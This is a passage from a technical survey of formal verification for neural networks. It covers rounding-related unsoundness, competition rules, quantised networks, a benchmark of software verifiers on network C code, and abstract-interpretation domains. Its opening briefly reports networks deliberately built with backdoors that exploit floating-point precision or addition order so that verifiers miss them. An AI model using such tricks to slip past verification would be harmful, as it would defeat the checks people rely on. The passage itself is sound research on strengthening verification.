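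The researchers then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations, including β-CROWN, whose method is part of α,β-CROWN. All ten configurations detected the easiest backdoor, but all missed the one that depended on precision and the one that depended on a rare order of additions. Missing the precision backdoor is more serious in practice, since both 32-bit and 64-bit deployments are common. The rare order did not occur in any of the eight environments the researchers tried, so missing that backdoor matters only if a verifier has to cover every conceivable order. The researchers constructed all of these networks deliberately, so the experiment does not show how often an honestly trained network goes wrong in this way.

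Szász and colleagues stress that running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not help. It would remove the verifier's own rounding errors, but the result would still describe a function that the deployed network does not compute.

### Checking counterexamples at VNN-COMP 2026

Competition organisers face the same difficulty when they check counterexamples. A verifier may find an input that violates the property by a tiny amount in its own arithmetic, and another program may compute a slightly different output for the same input. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP allowed for this by accepting counterexamples that broke the constraints by up to a fixed tolerance.

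However, the tolerance could change the problem. The small network with two ReLUs has a maximum output of exactly 2, so it only just satisfies y ≤ 2. A checker that accepted inputs up to 0.0001 outside the range [−1, 1] would accept x1 = 1.0001, x2 = 0, where y is 2.0002. One tool could then prove the property and another refute it, and the organisers would have to count both answers as correct.

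Ladner and colleagues describe the stricter rule for 2026. The input must satisfy the precondition exactly. The organisers then compute the output with a fixed reference program, ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 on a CPU, and ignore any output that the tool supplied. There are three possible verdicts:

| Output of the reference program | Verdict | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Violates the property exactly | Correct | Full points, and any tool that reported a proof loses 150 points |
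| Violates it only if the check allows an error of 10^−4 | Correct with tolerance | Full points, but no penalty for tools that reported a proof |
| Does not violate it even then | Incorrect | Loss of 150 points |

Suppose a tool submits an input as a counterexample to y ≤ 2 because it computed y = 2.00001, while ONNX Runtime computes 1.99995 for the same input. The tool keeps its points, but its answer does not count as evidence against a proof that y ≤ 2.

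The organisers call the rule a compromise because ONNX Runtime also rounds. Many competing tools reason about real numbers, and rounding can put a reference output near the boundary on the wrong side of it. A mathematically correct proof could in principle lose 150 points to a counterexample that exists only in floating point. Fixing the software version makes the verdicts reproducible, but another version might give different ones. The organisers check only counterexamples this way, so a proof counts as correct unless some tool refutes it.

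### Outward rounding and bit-exact code

An analyser that computes with intervals can account for rounding error by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. For the sum 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, evaluated left to right in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the addition gives the interval [2^24, 2^24 + 2] and the subtraction gives [0, 2]. This interval contains both the exact answer, 1, and the answer the program returns, 0.

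If the analyser instead computes 2^24 − 2^24 first, it gets [0, 0] and then [1, 1]. That interval is correct for real numbers, but a program that adds the terms from left to right returns 0, which is outside it. Szász and colleagues proved that an analysis with outward rounding contains the deployed program's output if it uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules as the program. If the program may use any order, analysing one arbitrary order does not guarantee this. Sorting the terms by size does not solve the problem, and the researchers suspect that finding the order with the smallest or largest result is NP-hard.

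PyRAT offers a similar rounding-safe mode. Outward rounding widens the intervals, which can make a true property unprovable, and it ties the guarantee to one implementation. Jia and Rinard point out that switching to Winograd's algorithm, or to hardware with shorter numbers, either invalidates the guarantee or requires a new analysis. They recommend that tools state which implementations their proofs apply to. A complete verifier also needs an optimisation solver that rounds safely. Exact solvers exist, but Jia and Rinard expected them to be too slow. Proofs from exact solvers would also apply only to networks that run in exact arithmetic, and Jia and Rinard knew of no deep learning library that provided it.

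Bit-exact verification of C code fixes the order of arithmetic operations, but the solver has to model every rounding step. The compiler must also preserve that order, and options such as GCC's `-ffast-math` allow it to rearrange sums for speed.

### Networks that compute with integers

Another remedy is to change the network. Quantisation replaces floating-point numbers with integers of a few bits. Tesla's Autopilot Hardware 3.0, for example, was designed for 8-bit networks. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, define each neuron in three steps:

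s = w_1·x_1 + … + w_n·x_n + b
t = ⌊s / 2^k⌋
y = max(0, min(2^N − 1, t))

The neuron adds its weighted inputs and the bias b to get s, divides s by 2^k and rounds down to get t, then limits t to the range from 0 to 2^N − 1 to get the output y. With inputs 5 and 3, weights 3 and −1, b = 2, k = 2 and N = 4, s is 14, and t and y are both 3. Integer addition gives the same sum in every order if the register is wide enough. For 784 inputs and 6-bit numbers, 23 bits are enough, and processors normally provide 32.

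Jia and Rinard describe a way to get the same benefit from floating-point hardware. If every activation is a multiple of s_0 and every weight a multiple of s_1, the exact sum of their products is a multiple of s_0·s_1. If s_0·s_1 is also more than twice a bound on the rounding error of any implementation, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result.

Verification methods for real numbers are much less useful for rounded networks. Over the real numbers, a ReLU is two straight lines, which suits linear programming. After rounding, it becomes a step function whose number of steps grows exponentially with the number of bits. Henzinger and colleagues therefore translated the network into a formula over bit-vectors and used an SMT solver. They first computed an interval for each neuron and removed the branches of the activation function that the interval ruled out.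 They also gave each variable only as many bits as it needed and reused multiplications (6x, for instance, is 3x shifted by one bit).

They tested local robustness on a 6-bit digit classifier with layers of 784, 64, 32 and 10 neurons. At the smallest distance, their method solved all 99 cases, while the best earlier encoding solved 92. At four times that distance, their method solved 54 of 97 and the earlier encoding solved 1. The median time for solved cases fell from 2,798 seconds to 5. Nearly all the improvement came from the intervals and branch removal. Without branch removal, the total number of solved cases dropped from 318 to 88, whereas switching off either of the other simplifications reduced it by at most three.

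### How hard integer networks are to verify

Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying quantised networks against bit-level properties is PSPACE-hard under two conditions. First, the postcondition is a formula in a bit-vector logic that can apply "and", "or" and "not" to all the bits of a number at once and test whether two numbers are equal. Second, the number of bits is part of the problem and is written in binary, so a width of about a million takes only 20 digits to specify. The result holds even with no restriction on the inputs.

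The proof uses these huge numbers to store truth tables. For the statement "for every x there is a y that differs from x", where x and y are each 0 or 1, one part of the network always outputs the bits 01, which list the two possible values of x. Another part outputs two bits that depend on the input and give the choice of y for each value of x. The postcondition tests whether the two outputs differ in every position, and the input that produces 10 passes. With k "for every" variables, the tables need 2^k bits, but the width is still short to write down. Deciding whether statements of this form are true is the standard PSPACE-complete problem.

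Networks on real devices use 4 or 8 bits, not 2^k. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, worked out which of the conditions matter:

| Network | Linear properties | Bit-vector properties |
|---|---|---|
| Weights already stored in the machine's format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Exact weights with a separately specified width, fixed point | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
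| The same, floating point with an exponent of constant width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| The same, floating point in general | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, and in NEXPTIME |

NEXPTIME is another name for NEXP. If the weights are in the machine's format, the file contains every bit of every weight, so the width cannot be exponentially larger than the file. An algorithm can then guess an input and run the network to check it, which places the problem in NP. The extra difficulty arises only when the property is written in bit-vector logic and the width is given separately, as a binary number.

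Verifiers handled much smaller networks with integers than with real numbers. Henzinger and colleagues offered their theorem as a partial explanation, but it does not explain the gap for a finished 8-bit network. A more likely cause is the staircase shape of the rounded ReLU, which prevents the solver from using linear programming. Henzinger and colleagues also acknowledged that their logic can express more than is needed for the usual properties, which are combinations of linear inequalities.

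### exp and tanh in the C library

Even C code does not always determine the result. IEEE 754 requires addition, multiplication, division and square root to return the nearest representable number, so the SoftSign calculation has only one correct answer. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that the standard only recommends this for functions such as exp and tanh. The exact value of such a function can lie so close to the midpoint between two representable numbers that a library needs many extra digits to round it correctly. Mainstream C libraries therefore use approximations, and the last digits can differ between libraries.

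The sigmoid, tanh, GELU and softmax all depend on math library functions such as `expf`, the 32-bit exponential in `math.h`. A C file that calls `expf` can give different results with different libraries. The choice of formula also affects the result. In real arithmetic, tanh(x) equals (e^(2x) − 1)/(e^(2x) + 1), but at x = 45 the exponential is too large for a 32-bit number and becomes infinity. The division then gives NaN, whereas a library's own `tanhf` returns 1. Softmax code often avoids this kind of overflow by subtracting a constant from all its inputs, which leaves the mathematical result unchanged but alters the rounding.

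A software verifier must assume something about what `expf` returns. If it allows any return value, it may report counterexamples that no real library can produce. If it uses one library's code, the verdict applies only to that library. Manino and colleagues considered two libraries, MUSL and CORE-MATH. MUSL is a widely used C library, and ESBMC already relies on it for some functions, but it guarantees only small errors for most functions. CORE-MATH rounds correctly, and its algorithms have formal proofs, but it has no square root, and its sine and cosine use 128-bit arithmetic, which most software verifiers do not support. Supplying either library's code defines the functions exactly but gives the verifier more code to analyse, and it improved the results only slightly in their experiments.

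## How well software verifiers do on network code

A bounded model checker can in principle decide any property of a feed-forward network's C code, but the solver may run out of time or memory, and the tool may contain bugs. To measure how often these problems occur, researchers need programs whose correct verdicts they already know.

### SV-COMP and NeuroCodeBench

Developers of software verifiers compare their tools every year at SV-COMP. Each task consists of a program, a property and the expected verdict. The 2026 edition had 61 verifiers for C and 36,402 C tasks (Beyer and Strejček, 2026, *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*). In a training phase before the final evaluation, the organisers run the tools, share the results, and let the teams fix bugs and resubmit. Adding tasks to SV-COMP is therefore also a way to get bugs in the tools fixed.

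The competition had no set of neural network programs when Manino, Menezes and colleagues (2023) published 607 of them in *NeuroCodeBench*. The later study by Manino and colleagues is about NeuroCodeBench 2.0, which has 912 programs. The property holds in 450 of them ("safe") and has a counterexample in 462 ("unsafe"), so a tool that guesses is right about half the time.

| Category | Safe | Unsafe | Source of the expected verdict |
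|---|---|---|---|
| Maths functions | 42 | 16 | Exhaustive testing |
| Activation functions | 44 | 13 | Exhaustive testing |
| Single layers | 43 | 43 | Construction |
| Hopfield networks | 46 | 34 | Construction |
| SAT networks | 48 | 48 | Construction |
| Polynomial approximation | 48 | 48 | Exhaustive testing |
| Lipschitz-bounded networks | 54 | 54 | Construction |
| Probability density (from VNN-COMP) | 22 | 13 | Replayed counterexamples |
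| Reinforcement learning (from VNN-COMP) | 103 | 193 | Replayed counterexamples |

The smallest programs call a single function such as `expf`. The largest contains a network with about 170,000 parameters.

### Where the expected verdicts come from

A 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values, few enough to test them all. Manino and colleagues did so to check 115 properties of the math and activation functions, such as whether `expf(x)` is always at least x + 1. They found 29 to be false, including the claim that SoftSign never decreases. These verdicts assume a math library that rounds correctly, so some could be wrong for another library.

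The sixteen polynomial networks also have a single input, and all approximate the same fourth-degree polynomial between −2 and 3. The researchers ran each network on every 32-bit number in that range to find its worst error, then wrote three properties whose error limit holds and three whose limit fails.

Other verdicts follow from how the researchers built the program. A linear layer whose weights form the identity matrix returns its input. A Hopfield network is a recurrent network that repairs corrupted patterns, and the ones in the benchmark restore a pattern of all ones when slightly fewer than half the entries are arbitrary. Raising an input never lowers an output in these networks, so running the two most extreme inputs gives correct bounds for all the others. The architecture of the Lipschitz-bounded networks guarantees that two outputs are never further apart than their inputs, so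 the output at the centre of a region plus the distance from the centre to a corner is an upper bound on the output throughout the region.

The SAT networks reuse the translation from logical formulas in the NP-hardness proof. Take the formula "(x1 or x2) and not x1". Each clause gets one ReLU, which outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true:

c1 = ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), c2 = ReLU(x1), y1 = 1 − c1 − c2.

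If both inputs are 0 or 1, y1 equals 1 exactly when the formula is true. A second output checks that the inputs really are 0 or 1:

y2 = x1 − ReLU(2·x1 − 1) + x2 − ReLU(2·x2 − 1).

For inputs between 0 and 1, y2 is zero if each input is exactly 0 or 1, and positive otherwise. The property is that y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0 never hold together, so every counterexample is a solution of the formula. In this case, the solution is x1 = 0, x2 = 1. The 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues used a different check in place of y2, but Manino and colleagues point out that every number from 0 to 1, including fractions, passes it.

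To get formulas with a solution, the researchers picked the solution first and generated only clauses that it satisfies. For formulas without one, they started from "x1 and not x1" and repeatedly replaced a clause c with the pair "c or x" and "c or not x", which together mean the same as c.

The last two categories come from the 2022 edition of VNN-COMP and include controllers for balancing a pole, flying in formation and docking a spacecraft. Each of the 206 unsafe tasks has at least one known counterexample that still works in the C code. The labels on the 125 safe tasks are less well supported because they come from network verifiers that reason about real numbers, and rounding could in principle make some of them wrong.

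Even with this care, ten tasks in the first version were faulty. In two lunar-lander programs, the numeric bounds were missing an exponent, so no input satisfied the precondition. Every property of such a program is trivially true, but one of the two was labelled "unsafe". A Hopfield task was wrongly labelled "safe", although its output approached 1 without quite reaching it for every input.

### Eight verifiers on 912 programs

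Manino and colleagues ran the SV-COMP 2024 versions of eight verifiers, with the settings the tools' developers had chosen. Each run had 900 seconds of processor time, 15 GB of memory and four cores.

| Verifier | Correct "safe" | Correct "unsafe" | Wrong "safe" | Wrong "unsafe" | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 66 | 305 | 0 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 76 | 86 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 44 | 71 | 0 | 82 | 715 |
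| PeSCo | 24 | 25 | 10 | 0 | 853 |
| CPAchecker | 18 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 9 | 27 | 0 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

On average, a tool answered 11% of the tasks correctly and 3% incorrectly, and gave no definite verdict on the rest. Of the 1,018 definite verdicts, 225 (22%) were wrong.

CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but a quarter of its verdicts were false alarms. It supplies a full counterexample with each alarm, so a user can find the mistake by replaying it. Pinaka was wrong in 82 of 197 verdicts and supplies no counterexample to check. PeSCo's ten errors, all on SAT networks, are worse because it reported false properties as proven, which leaves no counterexample to replay.

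SV-COMP tries to catch such errors by asking each tool for a witness, a record of its reasoning that a separate program can validate. Manino and colleagues relied on their own labels instead, because the validators are also software verifiers and could make the same mistakes on this code.

ESBMC solved 162 tasks without an error. All the researchers help develop ESBMC, though they say they treated it as an outside tool and changed nothing for the experiment. The developers of all eight tools could have seen about two thirds of the tasks beforehand, because the first version of the benchmark was part of SV-COMP 2024. The tools would therefore probably do worse on unfamiliar network code.

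### From one layer to a whole network

Success falls quickly as the programs grow. The next table gives the number of correct verdicts, with wrong ones in brackets, and the average over all eight tools:

| Category | Tasks | CBMC | ESBMC | Pinaka | Average correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 86 | 69 (7) | 72 | 59 (13) | 42% |
| Activation functions | 57 | 23 (33) | 27 | 19 (36) | 25% |
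| Maths functions | 58 | 22 (33) | 25 | 22 (33) | 16% |
| Lipschitz-bounded networks | 108 | 55 | 16 | 14 | 9.8% |
| SAT networks | 96 | 41 (24) | 16 | 1 | 7.6% |
| Polynomial approximation | 96 | 45 | 6 | 0 | 6.6% |
| Hopfield networks | 80 | 36 (24) | 0 | 0 | 5.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 296 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 3% |
| Probability density | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Even the category where the verifiers did best consists of very small programs, with layers of 2 to 10 entries. On the two sets from VNN-COMP, CBMC was the only tool to give any verdict. The networks in those sets have at most 512 neurons, while network verifiers can prove robustness for some networks with more than a million.

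ESBMC solved mostly small networks. Among the SAT networks, it solved all of those with five variables and four of those with eight, none of which had more than about 700 parameters. Of the 16 Lipschitz-bounded networks it solved, ten were of the smallest size, with layers four neurons wide. The other six were all unsafe, which a single counterexample is enough to show.

ESBMC's proofs for the much larger ACAS Xu networks in 2021 used coarse fixed-point numbers. Modelling 32-bit floating-point arithmetic is evidently far more expensive.

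### Supplying the math library

Many false alarms come from calls to `math.h` functions, which appear in 180 of the programs. For most of these functions, CBMC allows any return value, or any value in a plausible range, such as −1 to 1 for `cosf`.

Manino and colleagues repeated the experiment with the source code of a library added to each program, first MUSL and then CORE-MATH. The table gives correct verdicts over the whole benchmark, again with wrong ones in brackets:

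| Verifier | No library code | MUSL | CORE-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 (121) | 354 (25) | 375 (69) |
| Pinaka | 115 (82) | 123 (5) | 112 (24) |
| ESBMC | 162 (0) | 147 (3) | 131 (0) |
| PeSCo | 49 (10) | 46 (45) | 48 (10) |
| CPAchecker | 37 (0) | 46 (17) | 39 (0) |

For CBMC and Pinaka, MUSL removed most of the false alarms with little loss of correct answers. CBMC's remaining 25 errors are probably almost all on the SAT networks, which call none of the functions MUSL provides. When the researchers replayed CBMC's counterexamples for those networks, the outputs did not violate the property, and the cause remains unclear.

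The other tools gained little or got worse. For ESBMC, which already relied on parts of MUSL, the library mostly added more code. PeSCo and CPAchecker answered tasks they had previously rejected, but many of the new answers were wrong. UAutomizer and DIVINE returned "unknown" for all 912 programs with either library, including programs that use only ReLUs and would never execute the added code.

### ESBMC from 2018 to 2026

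The first benchmark appeared in 2023 with a test of six leading tools, all of which gave a large share of wrong verdicts. The researchers then submitted the benchmark to SV-COMP, and by the 2024 competition most of the errors on those tasks had disappeared. Several developers told the researchers informally that they had fixed their tools in response.

ESBMC was one of the tools with the most to fix. Manino and colleagues later ran its archived competition versions on NeuroCodeBench 2.0:

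| Version | Correct "safe" | Correct "unsafe" | Wrong "safe" | Wrong "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 83 | 27 | 10 | 73 |
| 2021 | 119 | 92 | 34 | 81 |
| 2022 | 350 | 71 | 234 | 81 |
| 2023 | 345 | 91 | 210 | 85 |
| 2024 | 76 | 86 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 134 | 97 | 10 | 0 |
| 2026 | 59 | 55 | 0 | 0 |

In 2022, a mistake in ESBMC's k-induction nearly quadrupled the number of "safe" verdicts. Nobody noticed the mistake until the first benchmark came out. The 2023 version of ESBMC gave 295 wrong verdicts, and the 2024 version gave none.

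The 2022 version gave 421 correct answers, up from 211 the year before, but this count overstates the improvement because most of the additional proofs were correct by luck. The faulty tool called 584 programs safe, of which 350 were. After the developers repaired it, 76 correct proofs remained.

Correct answers rose from 162 in 2024 to 231 in 2025, but the 2025 version also produced ten false proofs. The 2026 version made no errors but solved 114 tasks, fewer than either earlier version.

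NeuroCodeBench 2.0 joined SV-COMP in 2026 and had less effect than the first version. SV-COMP's *Benchmark Verification Tasks* (2026) places the network programs in a category for floating-point code, together with seven other sets. In the SV-COMP (2026) results, ESBMC's k-induction configuration scored highest in this category, with 1,009 of a possible 2,371 points. CBMC finished with −785 points and Pinaka with −351, because the competition deducts points for wrong verdicts. Both are listed as inactive, meaning that no team supported them during the training phase. The scores cover all eight sets, so they do not show how many of the lost points came from network code.

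### A cooling-tower controller at CERN

*Verification of neural networks meets PLC code*, by Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, examines several questions about one network, designed to control cooling towers for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. A programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that runs the same program in an endless cycle, operates the towers. The engineers wanted to use model predictive control, which solves an optimisation problem at every step, but this needs more computing power and memory than a PLC has, so they trained a network to imitate it.

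The network, a preliminary version, has four hidden layers of eight neurons. It takes three temperatures as input and chooses a fan speed and one of three operating modes (ventilation, showering or bypass). The researchers used PLCverif, a tool that translates PLC programs into a form that model checkers accept, with CBMC as the model checker. They represented each temperature as a whole number divided by ten, which limits the proof to inputs with one decimal place. CBMC unrolled the network's loops nine times and the PLC cycle twice, so that the researchers could check properties that compare two consecutive cycles.

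For comparison, the researchers also gave the network to Z3, a general SMT solver, and to nnenum, a network verifier. The times are in seconds, and a dash means the method could not express the property.

| Question | PLCverif with CBMC | Z3 | nnenum | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the network choose a given mode? (mean of 3) | 4,932 | 454 | under 1 | Yes |
| Can the fan speed fall in a given range? (mean of 4) | 6,162 | 1,741 | under 1 | Yes |
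| Does the fan stay between 60% and 100% in ventilation mode? | 2,469 | 1,049 | – | Yes |
| Does the mode remain ventilation when all temperatures rise? | 144 | 727 | under 1 | Yes |
| Can the softmax overflow and give a negative output? | 11 | – | – | No |
| Does a small change of input leave the mode the same? | 3,517 | 2,820 | – | Yes |

A counterexample does not always indicate a fault. For the first two questions, the tool tries to prove that no input leads to a given mode or speed, so a counterexample is an input that does. For the last question, counterexamples are unavoidable, because a small change to an input near the border between two modes can change the mode. The engineers wanted to find those borders.

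The fan-speed counterexample reveals a fault. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues say a run in the PLC manufacturer's simulator confirmed that the problem exists in the network. The counterexample alone is weaker evidence because the assertion for this property, as printed, lacks the "not" that the others have, so nearly any input would violate it.

Nnenum was thousands of times faster, but it checked a modified copy of the network instead of the PLC code. The researchers had to copy the weights out of the code by hand, remove the softmax and split the network in two, because nnenum accepted only one output. It could not check any property that involved both mode and speed, or two cycles. The researchers also tried the network verifiers α,β-CROWN and VeriNet, but gave up on both because of compatibility and reproducibility problems.

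The fourth method, exhaustive testing, did surprisingly well. With one decimal place, the three input temperatures have only 273,921 combinations, and a Python script tested all of them in 288 seconds, less time than PLCverif needed for most single properties. This works only for very small input spaces, since a fourth input with a hundred values would raise the time to eight hours.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues recommend using PLCverif for as many properties as it can handle, because it analyses the code that will run. For the rest, they would use a network verifier and replay its counterexamples in a simulator. Replaying them exposes false alarms, but it can't confirm that a property the network verifier proved using different number types also holds for the code.

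### Why the tools fail

Some of the failures have little to do with neural networks. 2LS has a list of mathematical functions and stops when it detects one in a program. CPAchecker stopped with an error at `memset`, a standard function that fills a block of memory, because its settings disabled support for that function. The error message includes the option that would enable it. Almost a third of all inconclusive results in the NeuroCodeBench experiments came within seconds, which suggests that the tools had rejected the program without attempting a proof. Developers can fix these problems one at a time, as they did before SV-COMP 2024.

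The long chains of bit-precise arithmetic are harder to handle. Manino and colleagues cite an experiment by Magalhães and colleagues (2023) in which software verifiers could not prove two matrix multiplication routines equivalent once the inputs exceeded 10 × 10 × 10 numbers, even though that code has no activation functions. For SAT networks with more than about 6,000 parameters, ESBMC's memory use dropped to almost nothing. The solver usually needs the most memory, so Manino and colleagues think ESBMC spent the whole 15 minutes on symbolic execution and never reached the solver. If so, a faster solver would not help in those cases.

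When the solver does start, it has no method suited to networks. A network verifier bounds the output quickly by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines, and it splits the problem into cases only where those bounds are too loose. A general floating-point solver instead works with the exact result of every operation.

As remedies, Manino and colleagues propose that software verifiers support the math library natively, so that users do not have to supply its source code, and include decision procedures made for network code. For both, they plan to borrow linear bounds and branch and bound from network verifiers and adapt them to floating-point arithmetic. The linear bounds would then have to enclose every rounded result as well as the exact one, which would make them somewhat looser.

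## Abstract interpretation: from program analysers to network analysers

The linear bounds that Manino and colleagues hope to borrow from network verifiers originally came from program analysis. They are a form of abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 as a general method for running a program on sets of values. A network analyser starts with a set that contains every permitted input, passes it through the layers, and checks whether the resulting set lies inside D_out.

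### Domains, transformers and the guarantee

The analyser needs an abstract domain, which is a family of shapes simple enough to store and compute with. Each element a of the domain stands for a set of concrete values, γ(a). For example, if a is the pair of intervals [−1, 1] and [−1, 1], γ(a) is the square of permitted inputs to the small network.

It also needs an abstract transformer for each operation in the network, to compute the shape after the operation from the shape before it. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, define a transformer f♯ for an operation f as sound if, for every shape a and every set of values c,

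c ⊆ γ(a) ⟹ f(c) ⊆ γ(f♯(a)).

If a shape covers all the values that enter the operation, the transformer's result covers all the values that leave it. The result may also cover values that never occur.

The first shape covers all permitted inputs, so the second covers everything the first layer can produce, and so on until the final shape covers every possible output. If the final shape lies inside D_out, the property holds. If part of it lies outside, that part may contain only values the network never produces, so the analyser has to return "unknown". The method is therefore sound but not complete.

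### Joins and widening

A program analyser also needs a join operation, which merges two shapes into one that covers both. Suppose s lies between −2 and 2 and the program runs `if (s > 0) h = s; else h = 0;`. The first branch gives h the interval [0, 2], the second gives it the value 0, and the join is [0, 2]. Without joins, the number of shapes could double at every "if", just as the number of activation patterns doubles with every ReLU.

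Widening ensures that the analysis of a loop ends. The earlier loop adds 2 to x while x < n. At the top of the loop, the analyser joins the values of x from before the loop with those from after each pass. If n has no upper limit, this gives [0, 0], [0, 2], [0, 4] and so on for ever. When a bound keeps growing, widening replaces it with infinity. The interval becomes [0, ∞), another pass adds nothing, and the analysis stops. It has proved that x is never negative but found no upper limit.

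Analysing a feed-forward network requires neither widening nor joins. Each layer runs once, so the analysis ends at the last layer, and a ReLU can have its own transformer instead of being treated as two branches and a join. Without these operations, the analysis can also use more kinds of shapes. The classical theory assumes a complete lattice, in which any collection of shapes has a smallest shape that covers them all. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) points out that the method still works for shapes without this property, as long as every operation has a sound transformer.

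### Intervals

The simplest domain stores a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each neuron. For a weighted sum b + w_1·x_1 + … + w_n·x_n, the upper bound uses u_i wherever w_i is positive and l_i wherever it is negative. The lower bound does the reverse. A ReLU never decreases, so its transformer only has to process the two ends:

ReLU([l, u]) = [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

As in the Frama-C example, this gives y the range [0, 4] in the small network, which is too wide to prove y ≤ 2.5.

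The true maximum is 2 because h1 and h2 cannot both be large. h1 reaches 2 only at the input (1, 1) and h2 only at (1, −1), but intervals do not record that both depend on x2. Lemesle and colleagues give a simpler case: if x lies in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic computes x − x as [−2, 2] instead of 0. However, an interval analysis takes only about twice as much computation as running the network once.

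### Zonotopes

Zonotopes keep track of such dependencies. Each neuron is a weighted sum of noise symbols, which are unknowns between −1 and 1 that the neurons share:

x_i = β_i + α_i1·ε_1 + … + α_im·ε_m.

The range of x_i is β_i plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. Subtracting x from itself now cancels every term and gives exactly 0. Weighted sums lose no precision, since a weighted sum of such expressions has the same form.

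A ReLU whose input is always positive leaves the expression unchanged, and one whose input is always negative replaces it with 0. The remaining case is l < 0 < u. Here the transformer encloses the bent graph of the ReLU between two parallel lines of slope a = u/(u − l). The lower line passes through the origin. The upper one connects the points (l, 0) and (u, u), and lies b = −ul/(u − l) above the lower one. The output is the middle line plus a new noise symbol for the distance to either side:

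ReLU♯(x) = a·x + b/2 + (b/2)·ε_new.

The two inputs of the small network become x1 = ε1 and x2 = ε2. Both ReLU inputs range from −2 to 2, so a = 1/2 and b = 1, and

h1 = 0.5·(ε1 + ε2) + 0.5 + 0.5·ε3
h2 = 0.5·(ε1 − ε2) + 0.5 + 0.5·ε4
y = ε1 + 1 + 0.5·ε3 + 0.5·ε4.

The ε2 terms cancel, and y lies between −1 and 3. The upper bound is better than with intervals but still above 2.5. The lower bound is worse, since a sum of two ReLUs is never negative.

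The same method works for other functions. For the sigmoid, the transformer uses the slope of the line joining the curve's values at the two ends of the input range, and a noise symbol covers the curve's deviation from a line with that slope, so no lookup table is needed. Rounding to a whole number changes a value by at most 0.5, so the transformer adds the term 0.5·ε_new. Each function enclosed this way adds a symbol, and operations take more computation as the symbols accumulate. PyRAT, the tool Lemesle and colleagues describe, can merge some symbols, which keeps the result sound but makes the bounds looser.

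### Linear bounds

DeepPoly stores two numbers and two expressions for each neuron: a numerical lower and upper bound, and a lower and upper bound that are linear expressions in other neurons. For a weighted sum, both expressions are the sum itself. For a ReLU with l < 0 < u, the bounds are

0 ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

The upper bound is the same line as in the zonotope. The lower bound here is flat, although DeepPoly can also use x itself.

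The precision comes from a step called back-substitution. To find an upper bound on an expression, the analyser replaces each neuron that has a positive coefficient with its upper expression and each neuron that has a negative coefficient with its lower one. It repeats this layer by layer until only inputs remain, and then inserts the numerical limits of the inputs. In the small network, each ReLU has the upper bound 0.5 times its input plus 1, so

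y = h1 + h2
≤ 0.5·(x1 + x2) + 1 + 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 1
= x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

If the analyser had stopped one step earlier and inserted the numerical bounds of h1 and h2, it would have obtained 4, the same result as with intervals. Going all the way back is more precise but takes more computation in a deep network. Singh and colleagues mention early stopping as a compromise.

The lower bound can use any slope λ between 0 and 1, because λ·x ≤ ReLU(x) holds for all of them. With the same λ for both ReLUs, y is at least 2λ·x1 and therefore at least −2λ. Setting λ = 0 gives a bound of 0, while λ = 1/2, the slope that the zonotope imposes, gives −1. According to its developers' description for Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN tunes its bounds by gradient ascent, the same kind of procedure that trains networks.

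No choice of slope improves the upper bound of 3. Any convex shape that covers the graph of a ReLU between −2 and 2 must contain the triangle with corners (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2). At the input (1, 0), both ReLUs receive 1, and the triangle allows each to output as much as 1.5, so an analyser that encloses each ReLU separately in a convex shape cannot rule out y = 3. An analyser that bounds the two ReLUs together can use the inequality y ≤ 1 + x1, which holds throughout the square and gives the exact maximum of 2. Lemesle and colleagues list one tool, MN-BaB, that handles several neurons at once. It is more common to split the problem into cases and compute new bounds in each.

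Results from VNN-COMP 2026 give an idea of how much linear bounds can prove without splitting. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for counterexamples and then applies CROWN, a method very close to DeepPoly, first with fixed slopes and then with tuned ones. It proved 54 of the 139 ACAS Xu properties that the leading tools proved, and 21 of 25 on a set of image classifiers. ACAS Xu properties often cover large regions of the input space, where many ReLUs can be on or off, whereas robustness properties cover small boxes around an image.

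### From APRON and ELINA to AI2 and DeepPoly

The Cousots' first numerical domain was intervals. In 1978 Patrick Cousot and Nicolas Halbwachs added convex polyhedra, which describe a set by any number of linear inequalities. Polyhedra are precise, but operations on them can take time exponential in the number of variables. Antoine Miné's octagons need less computation but allow only inequalities of the form ±x ± y ≤ c. In 2003 the analyser Astrée proved that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 contained no run-time errors.

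The APRON library later gave such domains a common interface, so that an analyser could switch between them. ELINA, from ETH Zurich, made several of them much faster by dividing the variables into groups with no constraints between them. This works well for typical programs, where most variables are largely unrelated. But in a fully connected layer, every neuron depends on every neuron in the previous layer, so there are no separate groups to find.

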